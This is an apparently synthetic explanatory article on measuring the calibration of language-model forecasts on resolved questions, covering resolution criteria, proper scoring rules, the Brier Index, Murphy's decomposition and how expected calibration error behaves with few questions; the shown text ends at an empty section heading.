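# Calibration of language model forecasts on resolved questions, and how training on a model's own judgements can distort it

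## What a language model's forecast is and how a resolved question grades it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question about a future event, such as an election or a central bank's next decision, it can reply with a probability. A *resolved question* is a question about an event, with written criteria and a known outcome, recorded as 1 for yes or 0 for no. With enough resolved questions, researchers can check a model's *calibration*. A model is calibrated if 70% of the events it gives a probability of 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration matters to anyone who acts on a forecast. For example, a borrower told that a rate rise is 70% likely needs that figure to be right, because it affects how much they should pay for protection against the rise.

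### One question from start to finish

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked a group of current models whether the Bank of Korea would hold its policy rate at 2.50% in its decision due on 16 July 2026. This was one of 287 questions in their test set, all with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. A model has to forecast as of that date, using only information published before it. For central-bank decisions, the threshold in the question is the rate in force on the forecast date, so the outcome cannot influence the wording. The outcome is taken from the official announcement.

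Each model received the question, its background and resolution criteria, the forecast date and the deadline. It had to return a number from 0 to 1 for the probability that the question would resolve yes, with a short rationale. In one condition it had no tools. In the others it could make up to 100 searches and page reads, using a news archive that ended at the forecast date, web pages screened for information from after that date, or both.

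Without tools, the models extrapolated from a long run of unchanged rates and gave a probability between 0.60 and 0.83 that the bank would hold its rate. Models that searched found a split vote on the bank's committee, guidance from its governor and accelerating inflation, and all of them lowered their forecasts to 0.30 or less. The bank raised the rate, so the question resolved no and the outcome is 0. A common way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The forecast of 0.83 scores 0.69, the forecast of 0.30 scores 0.09, and a forecast of 0.50 would have scored 0.25.

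### Resolution criteria and the people or programs that apply them

A rate decision is easy to grade because an official body publishes it. Questions about most other events need more careful drafting. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes a question, with a forecast date of 3 December 2025, about whether representatives of Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire agreement before 1 March 2026. Under the criteria, only a written agreement signed by authorised representatives of both governments and confirmed by official state sources or major news outlets counts. An informal understanding or one side's declaration of a pause does not. The model also saw ten summaries of recent news articles, including some in which American officials described a deal as close and others in which the Kremlin ruled out major concessions.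 A forecaster who expects only that the shooting will stop should give a different probability from one who expects a signed agreement. Without the criteria, nobody could tell which of these events a probability of 20% referred to.

Increasingly, another language model with access to later news then applies the criteria. *CruxBench* (2026) instructs its resolving model to put precision first and to mark a question as unresolvable if the data are missing, the criteria are ambiguous, the evidence is only indirect, or the model cannot establish when the event first occurred. Questions without a definite answer are dropped, which forecasting platforms call annulment.

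Such resolvers make mistakes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,499 questions and resolve them some months later. An expert forecaster then re-resolved 100 of them by hand and found two wrong answers, plus two questions that the system should have annulled. From this the team estimates that about 5% of resolutions are wrong and that about 4% of questions need annulment, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. Questions are hard to resolve when a "no" requires proof that something obscure did not happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under particular orders. Somebody has to go through the list to settle that, because a search could return nothing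 even if the names were added. Such errors limit what any check of calibration can find. If a resolver flips two outcomes in a hundred at random, events that a perfect forecaster put at 100% will seem to happen 98% of the time.

The *base rate* of a set of questions is the share that resolve yes. It depends heavily on how the questions are produced. In Wang and colleagues' set, 62% resolved yes, compared with 29% in Bosse and colleagues' set. Many questions in the second set asked whether an institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, and these nearly always resolved no because large institutions are slow. Models forecasting on this set gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%, which were too high for its base rate but would have been too low for a base rate of 62%.

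### Ways to get a probability out of a model

The most direct way to get a forecast from a language model is to ask for a number and read what the model writes. Wang and colleagues do this, as do most forecasting benchmarks.

Another way to get a forecast is to use the probabilities the model computes as it writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the answer has to be "yes" or "no", the probability of the "yes" token can serve as the forecast, provided the company that runs the model gives access to it. The last way is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of "yes" answers as the forecast.

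The probability a model writes, the probability it puts on the "yes" token, and the share of its sampled answers that are "yes" can all differ. A model may write 0.70 and still answer "yes" in all twenty samples, just as a person who thinks rain is 70% likely will say yes every time if allowed only one word. If the model answers at once and sampling follows its token probabilities unchanged, the share of yes answers will approach the probability on the "yes" token. If it reasons first, the two can differ, because the token probability depends on the one chain of reasoning before it, while the share of samples averages over many chains.

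Wording also affects the probabilities read from a model. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a patient assessment in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt might give the two phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, while a rewording with the same information might give them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the combined probability of urgency stays at 0.60. Written numbers have their own distortions, including rounding and habits of following instructions. In Dixon's experiments with two models, probabilities derived from phrases did better than the number the same model printed, but only after a fitted correction converted them into probabilities of the states in question. The raw phrase probabilities were not good estimates, and the order of the evidence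 still made a difference, so no single way of reading a forecast from a model can be treated as giving its true one.

The probability a model writes down varies from one attempt to the next. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran a searching agent five times on a single question. All five runs started at 0.5, then diverged because their searches found different evidence, and the standard deviation between them was 0.20. Many researchers therefore combine several forecasts. Turtel and colleagues asked their untrained model each question five times, and scoring the median instead of each forecast separately improved its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179.

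The software around the model can also change or replace its number before grading, so a published score can include numbers the model never wrote. Murphy's program limits submitted forecasts to between 0.02 and 0.98. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces any unusable answer with equal probabilities for all the options. In one condition, this happened in about 19% of forecasts by one of its twelve models. From here on, a model's forecast or stated probability means the number it writes, unless the text names another measure.

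### Live forecasting and backtesting

A model's answer is a forecast only if its training did not already give it the outcome. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which a model's training text contains little or no information about the world. This date is imprecise. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench* that it is usually estimated from the dates of the text in the main training run, and that later training can add newer knowledge. In the Bank of Korea test, the developers of only three of the eight models that searched gave a precise cutoff, in April or June 2026. Wang and colleagues had to estimate one for most of the others. They also looked at how the models did without tools. The best of them reached a Brier score of about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. A model that had been trained on the outcomes should have done far better.

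*Live forecasting* removes the doubt by asking only questions that have no known answer when the forecasts are submitted. Karger and colleagues' benchmark releases 1,000 such questions every two weeks. The results can take a long time to arrive, since some questions resolve after a week and others after ten years. A model released next spring also can't be tested on this autumn's questions under the same conditions.

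*Backtesting* means asking about past events as if they were still open. The Bank of Korea question was a backtest, with instructions to answer "as someone standing at the information as-of date". A backtest gives results at once and can be repeated on another model. Ye and colleagues replay each past event at several dates, using only news articles dated up to each date, to track how the forecast changes as evidence comes in. The constant risk is leakage, where the forecaster gets information about the outcome that it shouldn't have.

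One compromise is to save the evidence while questions are open and test models on it later. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved results from four search services every two days while 150 prediction-market questions were open, and gave these results to models after the outcomes were known. This keeps out later web pages, but the outcomes may still be in a newer model's training data, so they rank only models released before the questions opened.

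### The stages of training

The number a model writes as its forecast depends on its training, which usually runs in stages. *Pretraining* adjusts the model's parameters on a vast body of text so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. *Fine-tuning on examples* does the same with a smaller set of answers to imitate. Ye and colleagues, for instance, recorded a large model's searches and forecasts on past events and fine-tuned a smaller model on the recordings. In *preference training*, people or another model compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *reinforcement learning from a reward*, the model makes several attempts, a rule scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely, so the model needs no answer to copy. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to forecasting.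 Its model made four forecasts of each event, a rule scored each forecast against the actual outcome, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the four.

### Why one outcome settles so little

The rate rise in Korea is not enough to show that 0.83 was a bad forecast or that 0.30 was a good one. An event forecast at 70% should fail to happen three times in ten, so a single failure doesn't prove the forecast wrong. As Bosse and colleagues point out, the right answer to a forecasting question is a probability, but we see only a single draw. Suppose one forecaster says 70% and another says 60%, and the event does not happen. The first gave that result a chance of 0.30 and the second 0.40, so it favours the second by odds of only four to three. If the event had happened, it would have favoured the first by seven to six. Either result is weak evidence, so it takes many questions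 to tell the two forecasters apart.

A wrong forecast counts more against a model when the forecast was extreme. Wang and colleagues also asked whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models gave this a probability between 0.72 and 0.99, in line with industry expectations, and the film took $43.1 million. This result is strong evidence against a forecast of 0.99, which should miss only about one time in a hundred, and weak evidence against 0.72. It refutes neither, because a single event can refute only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1.

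Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts. Tao and colleagues found that when one model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave an event a probability of around 5%, the event happened 38% of the time. Any one of those events could have happened even if its forecast was sound, so the miscalibration was visible only across the whole group.

Outcomes are slow to arrive, however, while a model can produce and grade its own answers immediately, so its judgements are a tempting substitute for outcomes in training. But a model acting as judge usually works from the same information as the forecaster, so its errors can pass into the training, as *Future-as-Label* warns, whereas an outcome adds information the forecaster did not have. The two questions are therefore whether the probabilities that language models state match what happens, and how training on a model's own judgements affects that match.

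## What calibration means and how it differs from accuracy

Calibration comes down to one condition. With Y for the outcome of a question, a forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p it uses,

P(Y = 1 | forecast = p) = p.

The left side is the chance of a yes given that the forecast was p. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the condition to questions with more than two answers. For example, on the days when a forecaster gives a particular set of probabilities for rain, hail, snow and sunshine, each kind of weather has to occur as often as forecast. Meteorologists, who developed much of this theory, call calibration *reliability*.

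A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and people forecast the probability of two heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should say 0.25 in every round. One who has seen the first toss should say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. One who has seen both can say 0 or 1 and never be wrong. All three are calibrated. More generally, Bröcker proves that a forecast is calibrated exactly when it is the correct probability given some body of information, however small.

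A forecaster who gives the base rate for every question is at the bottom of this scale. If 29% of a set of questions resolve yes, a constant forecast of 0.29 is perfectly calibrated on that set. It is also nearly useless, because it wouldn't help a lender, for example, decide which borrowers are likely to default. It still has some value, since nobody knows the base rate for certain in advance, and the models in Bosse and colleagues' test overestimated it.

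Calibration protects people whose aims the forecaster does not know. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies users who each choose actions based on forecasts and have their own gains and losses. It measures each user's regret, which is how much worse they do than if they had taken the single best action every time. With calibrated forecasts, every user's average regret per forecast shrinks towards zero. Tuning forecasts to one scoring rule, such as the Brier score, does not guarantee this, although some miscalibrated forecasts do achieve it. The standard is modest, since always forecasting the base rate also meets it.

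### Accuracy, discrimination and extreme forecasts

Suppose 100 resolved questions are of two kinds. Of the 50 "likely" questions, 35 resolved yes, and of the 50 "unlikely" ones, 5 did, so the base rate is 40%. The table compares five forecasters, treating these frequencies as long-run frequencies. All the forecasters except the one in the top row can tell the two kinds apart.

| Forecast on likely / unlikely questions | Calibrated? | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
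|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 / 0.40 | Yes | 60% | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 0.70 / 0.10 | Yes | 80% | 0.81 | 0.150 |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | No, too high on both | 80% | 0.81 | 0.160 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | No, too extreme | 80% | 0.81 | 0.196 |
| 0.45 / 0.35 | No, too timid | 60% | 0.81 | 0.213 |

*Accuracy* here is the share of questions on which the forecast was on the right side of 50%. (Forecasting researchers also use the word loosely for a good Brier score.) Forecasts of 0.70 and 0.99 count the same, so accuracy doesn't measure overconfidence. It is also a poor guide on rare events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of whether an earthquake above magnitude 9.3 will happen in a given year. There were three in the last century, so a forecaster who always stays below 50% will be right about 97% of the time. Paleka and colleagues accept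 accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not, counting ties as half. Only the order of the forecasts matters, which is why four of the five forecasters have the same AUROC of 0.81. Halving every forecast from a calibrated model would make it miscalibrated without changing its AUROC.

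Real models can also differ in which is better calibrated and which discriminates better. Turtel and colleagues trained versions of one model with different scoring rules as the reward and tested them on 965 questions. The version trained on the log score had the smallest average gap between forecast and observed frequency, at 0.043 compared with 0.057 for the version trained on the Brier score, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.741 compared with 0.751. These differences are small and can shift between training runs, so they support the conclusion that the best-calibrated model need not discriminate best more strongly than the conclusion that either reward is superior.

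Forecasts can also differ in how extreme they are without differing in the knowledge behind them, as with the forecasters at 0.70 / 0.10 and 0.99 / 0.01. A forecaster who knew more could justify more extreme numbers, so you can't tell from the numbers alone whether a forecaster is overconfident.

### Proper and improper scores

The Brier score of one forecast is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. The *log score* is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

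A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes the probability is q can expect no better score from any other report than from q itself. If every other report does worse on average, the rule is strictly proper. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines. The expected score for reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. A dishonest or mistaken report therefore worsens the expected score by the square of its distance from q. The log score is also strictly proper, because its expected value has slope q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive below p = q and negative above it, so it is highest at p = q.

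The absolute error |p − y| looks like a more natural measure of distance, but it is not proper. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q),

a straight line in p, so the best report is always at one end. A forecaster who believes 0.7 can expect an error of 0.42 from saying so and 0.30 from saying 1. Anyone paid by absolute error should therefore report only 0 or 1, except at q = 0.5, where every report does equally well. Accuracy is proper but not strictly so, because a forecaster who believes 0.7 loses nothing by reporting 0.51 or 0.99.

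The Brier and log scores can still rank forecasters differently. On the 100 questions above, the forecaster who says 0.99 or 0.01 has a better Brier score than the constant forecast of 0.40 (0.196 against 0.240) but a worse log score (−0.93 against −0.67, using natural logarithms), because the log score penalizes confident misses more heavily. An event that happens after a forecast of 0 adds 1 to the Brier total but makes the log score minus infinity.

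This makes the log score sensitive to mistakes in resolving questions. Paleka and colleagues show that when there are such mistakes, a forecaster can get a better log score by keeping forecasts away from 0 and 1 than by reporting the true probability.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but people in a contest may have a different goal. Satopää and colleagues studied a tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, whose organisers named the top 2% of participants each year "superforecasters". About ten days before questions resolved, these forecasters' estimates of the probability of change became too low on average. Someone who believes 0.05 but reports 0.005 improves their Brier score from 0.0025 to 0.000025 if the event doesn't happen, which they expect 95% of the time. The lower report worsens their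 expected score by about 0.002 per question because of rare large losses, but a forecaster hoping to finish first may accept that risk. Satopää and colleagues suspect that this motive explains the low estimates but cannot confirm it.

### The Brier Index

Brier scores are hard to read because they are in squared units. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose the *Brier Index*:

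Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(mean Brier score)).

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100, a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, and always being certain of the wrong outcome scores 0. The index became the main measure on ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues' benchmark, in March 2026. After adjusting for question difficulty, the benchmark's superforecasters then had a Brier score of 0.086 (an index of 70.6), and the best models had 0.103 (67.9).

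An index of 70.6 is the score a forecaster would get by giving 70.6% to everything that happens and 29.4% to everything that does not. It is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. A forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every other event would have an accuracy of 100% but an index of only 51.

Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but corrected this after readers objected. With a single question, the index is 100 × (1 − |p − y|), which falls linearly with absolute error, so the best report is again 0 or 1. The problem shrinks as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the report that maximises the expected index is already very close to 70%. The index also ranks forecasters exactly as the Brier score does, provided that the square root is taken after averaging.

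The index does change the distances between scores, however. A fall in the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point to the index, while a fall from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. When Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend in model scores as a straight line, switching to the index moved the date at which models would match superforecasters from March to May 2027.

### Murphy's split of the Brier score

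Since the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, it helps to separate them. The standard method comes from Allan Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (a different Murphy from the author of the searching agent described earlier). Group the forecasts by their value. Let group k contain n_k of the N forecasts, all equal to p_k, let o_k be the share of them that came true, and let b be the base rate of the whole set. Then

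Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability, where

- uncertainty = b(1 − b)
- resolution = the sum over groups of (n_k/N)(o_k − b)²
- reliability = the sum over groups of (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)².

Two of these names are misleading. *Resolution* measures how far the outcome frequencies in the groups differ from the base rate, and is unrelated to whether a question has resolved. It is a form of discrimination, so higher is better. *Reliability* here measures miscalibration, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

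For example, the forecaster at 0.80 / 0.20 in the table made 50 forecasts of 0.8, of which 35 came true, and 50 of 0.2, of which 5 did. The base rate is 0.4, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The observed frequencies of 0.7 and 0.1 are each 0.3 from the base rate, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Each forecast is 0.1 above its observed frequency, so reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. The Brier score is 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.16, which matches a direct calculation.

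Siegert explains the terms more simply in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. If each forecast is replaced with the observed frequency of its group, here 0.7 or 0.1, the score becomes 0.15. If every forecast is replaced with the base rate, the score becomes 0.24. Reliability is how much worse the forecaster scores by not using the observed frequencies, 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01. Resolution is how much the observed frequencies improve on the base rate, 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09.

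A fitted formula can remove miscalibration after the forecasts are made, but Zhu and Ebert point out in their notes on weather forecasts that no such correction can improve resolution. If a forecaster gives two kinds of event the same probability, the formula will give both the same adjusted probability.

Bröcker shows that every strictly proper score splits in the same way. For the log score, with its sign reversed so that lower is better, the example gives 0.673 − 0.205 + 0.032 = 0.500. Miscalibration makes up about 6.5% of this total, compared with 6.3% of the Brier score. The difference is small because none of the forecasts is extreme.

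Splitting a score into reliability and resolution can reveal differences between language model forecasts that the total hides. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, organised calls to Claude Opus 4.6 in five ways, including independent forecasts, debate and a requirement to reach consensus, and tested them on 100 prediction-market questions. They predicted a pattern of reliability and resolution for each arrangement. For example, they expected consensus to produce little miscalibration but also little resolution, because forced agreement removes useful differences. Three of the five predictions held, but no difference between two arrangements remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence for any of the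 patterns.

Real forecasts take many values, so researchers have to pool similar ones, and Siegert notes that the three terms may then not add up exactly. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the split, when computed from a finite sample, overestimates how good a score recalibration could achieve.

### The conclave example

Paleka and colleagues use a papal election to argue that calibration can penalise useful forecasts. There are 100 cardinals, with one question for each about whether he will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95.

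The constant forecast looks perfectly calibrated, because exactly 1% of the events it put at 1% happened. The forecaster who picked out front-runners looks worse, because 20% of the events at 10% happened and none of those at 0.5% did. But this forecaster has the better Brier score, (0.9² + 4 × 0.1² + 95 × 0.005²)/100, or about 0.0085, compared with 0.0099 for the constant forecast. In Murphy's decomposition, picking out front-runners added about 0.0005 of miscalibration and 0.0019 of resolution.

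This apparent failure comes from estimating calibration from one event, whereas the definition of calibration refers to the long run. The hundred questions amount to one event because exactly one cardinal can win. Whoever won, the constant forecast would have looked perfectly calibrated and the other forecaster would have looked miscalibrated. If a front-runner wins, the frequency among the five front-runners is 20%, and if an outsider wins, it is 0%. It can never be 10%, even if 10% was the right probability for each of them. If 10% was right, the frequency would average out at 10% over many such conclaves.

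The Brier comparison depends on the same single event. If an outsider had won, the forecaster with front-runners would have scored about 0.0104, worse than the constant forecast. If the 10% figures were right, a front-runner and an outsider were about equally likely to win, and that forecaster's average score is about 0.0095, still better than the constant forecast's 0.0099.

Part of the objection holds even with unlimited data. Over many conclaves, both forecasters would be calibrated, so calibration could not show which was more useful. A slightly miscalibrated forecaster can also be much more useful than a calibrated one, as the forecasters at 0.80 / 0.20 and 0.40 / 0.40 show. The definition of calibration is still sound, but calibration alone is not enough to rank forecasters. Paleka and colleagues recommend computing at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration.

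### Scores from sets with different base rates

The Brier score of 0.0085 on the conclave questions is low mostly because 99 of the 100 answers were no. The same score would be remarkably good on questions about central-bank decisions. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a base rate of 50% and 0.0475 for one of 5%.

Skill at forecasting rare events therefore has little effect on the overall score. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set with 50 questions at each of these base rates. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no foresight on the others scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others, scores about 0.10, which is better.

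The same effect makes it misleading to compare raw scores from different studies. Turtel and colleagues' untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186 on a test set in which 28.5% of questions resolved yes. A constant forecast at that base rate would have scored 0.204, so the model improved on it by about 9%. Wang and colleagues' best model without tools scored about 0.20 on a set with a base rate of 62%, where a constant forecast at the base rate would have scored 0.236. This model improved on the constant forecast by about 15%, although its raw score was worse than that of Turtel and colleagues' model.

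Even this comparison is rough, because two question sets with the same base rate can differ in difficulty. The base rate is also often too easy to beat. Siegert recommends a stronger benchmark where outcomes have trends or tend to persist, as central-bank rates do. The safest comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions.

### Bias, information and noise

Murphy's reliability term does not show the direction of an error. The forecaster who gives 0.80 on the likely questions and 0.20 on the unlikely ones is 0.1 too high on both. One who gave 0.80 and 0.00 would be 0.1 too high on the likely questions and 0.1 too low on the unlikely ones. Its average forecast would equal the base rate, but its forecasts would be too extreme. Both have a Brier score of 0.16, with the same three terms, although the first needs to lower its forecasts and the second needs to move them toward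 the base rate.

Satopää and colleagues divide forecast error in a way that separates such cases:

- *Bias* is a systematic tendency to put probabilities too high or too low.
- *Information* is the part of the variation in forecasts that goes together with the outcomes.
- *Noise* is the variation that does not.

Their coin game shows how noise works. Suppose the forecaster sees two tosses and assumes both count, but only one does. It forecasts 1 when both are heads and 0 otherwise. Its average forecast is 0.25, which matches the base rate, so it has no bias. The variance of its forecasts is 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome is only 0.0625, the same as for the forecaster who saw just the first toss. The remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise. It raises the Brier score from that forecaster's 0.125 to 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1875 that a constant forecast of 0.25 would get.

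This noise looks like overconfidence. When the forecaster says 1, two heads come up only half the time, and when it says 0, they come up one time in six. In Murphy's terms, the irrelevant toss raises miscalibration from 0 to 0.083 and lowers resolution from 0.063 to 0.021. Recalibration could correct the miscalibration but not restore the lost resolution. Averaging could do both if many forecasters saw the same relevant toss and each saw a different irrelevant one, because their average forecast would approach 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads on the relevant toss. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging of human forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise.

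With real questions, Satopää and colleagues estimate the three components from a statistical model. In this model, an event happens if a hidden total of signals, Z*, is above zero, and the forecaster perceives this total as Z. Both follow bell curves. Bias is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*, information is the covariance of Z and Z*, and noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance. They use this unbounded scale because on the probability scale, which runs from 0 to 1, a large bias leaves less room for noise.

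The model attributed about half of the forecasters' avoidable Brier score in the intelligence tournament to noise, a quarter to bias and a quarter to missing information. Training in probabilistic reasoning, which the organisers had designed to reduce bias, helped almost entirely by reducing noise. These figures depend on the model, and Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that its noise term might absorb systematic effects that the model leaves out.

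If a language model exaggerates in the same way on every run, its forecasts vary more from question to question than the outcomes support, so part of its error counts as noise. Averaging repeated runs would not remove this error, because every run contains the same exaggeration. Asking the model each question several times helps to distinguish the exaggeration from random scatter.

Turtel and colleagues applied the split to their trained models. The versions trained on the log score and the Brier score had almost the same Brier scores, 0.1653 and 0.1648 respectively. However, the log-trained version had gained more from lower noise, and the Brier-trained version more from better information. Someone who acts on a single forecast has reason to prefer low noise, while someone who can average several forecasts can accept more noise to get better information.

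## Estimating calibration error from a limited number of questions

Calibration is defined over the long run, but forecasters are often tested on only a few hundred resolved questions. With so few questions, any estimate of calibration error partly reflects chance, and the most common estimate counts that chance variation as error.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Each point in a *reliability diagram* represents a group of forecasts, called a bin, such as those from 0 to 0.1 or from 0.1 to 0.2. The point's horizontal position is the bin's average forecast, and its vertical position is the share of the bin's questions that resolved yes. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal when the forecasts were too high and above it when they were too low. An overconfident forecaster has points above the diagonal on the left and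 below it on the right.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested language models on 300 questions from the US prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic has since replaced:

| Bin | Questions | Average forecast | Share that resolved yes | Forecast minus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
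| 0.0–0.1 | 36 | 0.054 | 0.194 | −0.141 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 32 | 0.151 | 0.188 | −0.037 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 42 | 0.248 | 0.333 | −0.085 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 31 | 0.359 | 0.355 | +0.004 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 36 | 0.439 | 0.333 | +0.106 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 34 | 0.566 | 0.353 | +0.213 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 29 | 0.641 | 0.724 | −0.083 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 24 | 0.751 | 0.542 | +0.210 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 16 | 0.854 | 0.688 | +0.167 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20 | 0.946 | 0.700 | +0.246 |

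*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin k has n_k of the N forecasts, with an average forecast of p_k and an observed frequency of o_k, then

ECE = the sum over bins of (n_k/N) × |p_k − o_k|.

For example, the top bin contributes 20/300 × 0.246 = 0.016. The ten bins sum to 0.120, so the forecasts were off by 12 percentage points on average. ECE does not show the direction of the gaps, and neither does Murphy's reliability term, which squares them.

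### How the choice of bins changes the result

Nel's bins all have the same width, which leaves some with few questions. The gap of 0.167 in the 0.8–0.9 bin is based on 16 questions, and would have changed by 0.125 if two of them had resolved the other way. Giving every bin the same number of questions instead helps when forecasts are close together. If most forecasts are below 0.1, equal-width bins group 0.01 with 0.09, although one is nine times the other. Equal-count bins separate them, but may put a few high forecasts in one very wide bin. Language models also repeat round numbers, so exactly equal counts may require splitting identical forecasts between bins.

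Errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose the 0.7–0.8 bin has 50 forecasts of 0.71, of which 40 came true, and 50 of 0.79, of which 35 did. The first group was 0.09 too low and the second 0.09 too high. The bin's average forecast and observed frequency are both 0.75, so it adds nothing to the ECE.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it, because errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel. They also show that for any fixed set of bins, some pattern of outcomes gives a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. That case is contrived, but binning also hid error in their tests on an image classifier. The classifier's calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins, and finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

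Finer bins need more data. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, derives the largest number of bins that still lets a test detect a given amount of miscalibration. In his example, the calibration errors alternate in direction 50 times across the range and average 0.127 in size. With 5,000 observations, a test whose rates of false alarms and misses add up to 10% can use up to 303 bins. The limit grows with the square of the sample size, so the same formula allows only one bin with 300 observations. The trade-off also applies to yes-or-no questions, though the exact numbers do not, because the formula is a large-sample approximation for forecasts of continuous quantities. A few hundred questions can therefore support only a coarse diagram.

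### The error that chance produces

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually have a positive ECE. If 30 independent events each have a probability of 0.5, the chance that exactly 15 happen is only about one in seven. Any other result leaves a gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, and because ECE takes absolute values, a gap in one bin cannot offset a gap in another.

In a bin of n calibrated forecasts near p, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the average gap between that frequency and p is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. For 300 calibrated forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, in ten bins of 30, the expected gap is about 0.03 in the outermost bins and 0.07 in the middle ones, which gives an expected ECE of just under 0.058. The expected ECE would be 0.081 with twenty bins and 0.041 with five. Reducing it to 0.01 with ten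 bins would take about 10,000 questions.

The number of questions in each of Nel's bins also implies a chance level of 0.058, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. The measured 0.120 is about four standard deviations above this, so Claude Opus 4.5 really was miscalibrated on these questions. Smaller values are harder to interpret. With ten bins and evenly spread forecasts, the chance level for Turtel and colleagues' 965 questions would be about 0.03, and their two trained versions had average gaps of 0.043 and 0.057.

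The upward bias that chance adds to ECE depends on how well calibrated the forecaster is, so it does not simply cancel out when two models are compared. If the true gap in a bin is large, chance is as likely to shrink it as to widen it, and the bias nearly disappears. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that the bias is greatest for well-calibrated forecasters. ECE is therefore poor at distinguishing between them. In the example with 300 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are wrong by 0.03 in every bin has an expected ECE of 0.063, only 0.005 above that of a perfectly calibrated one.

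### Corrected and smoothed estimates

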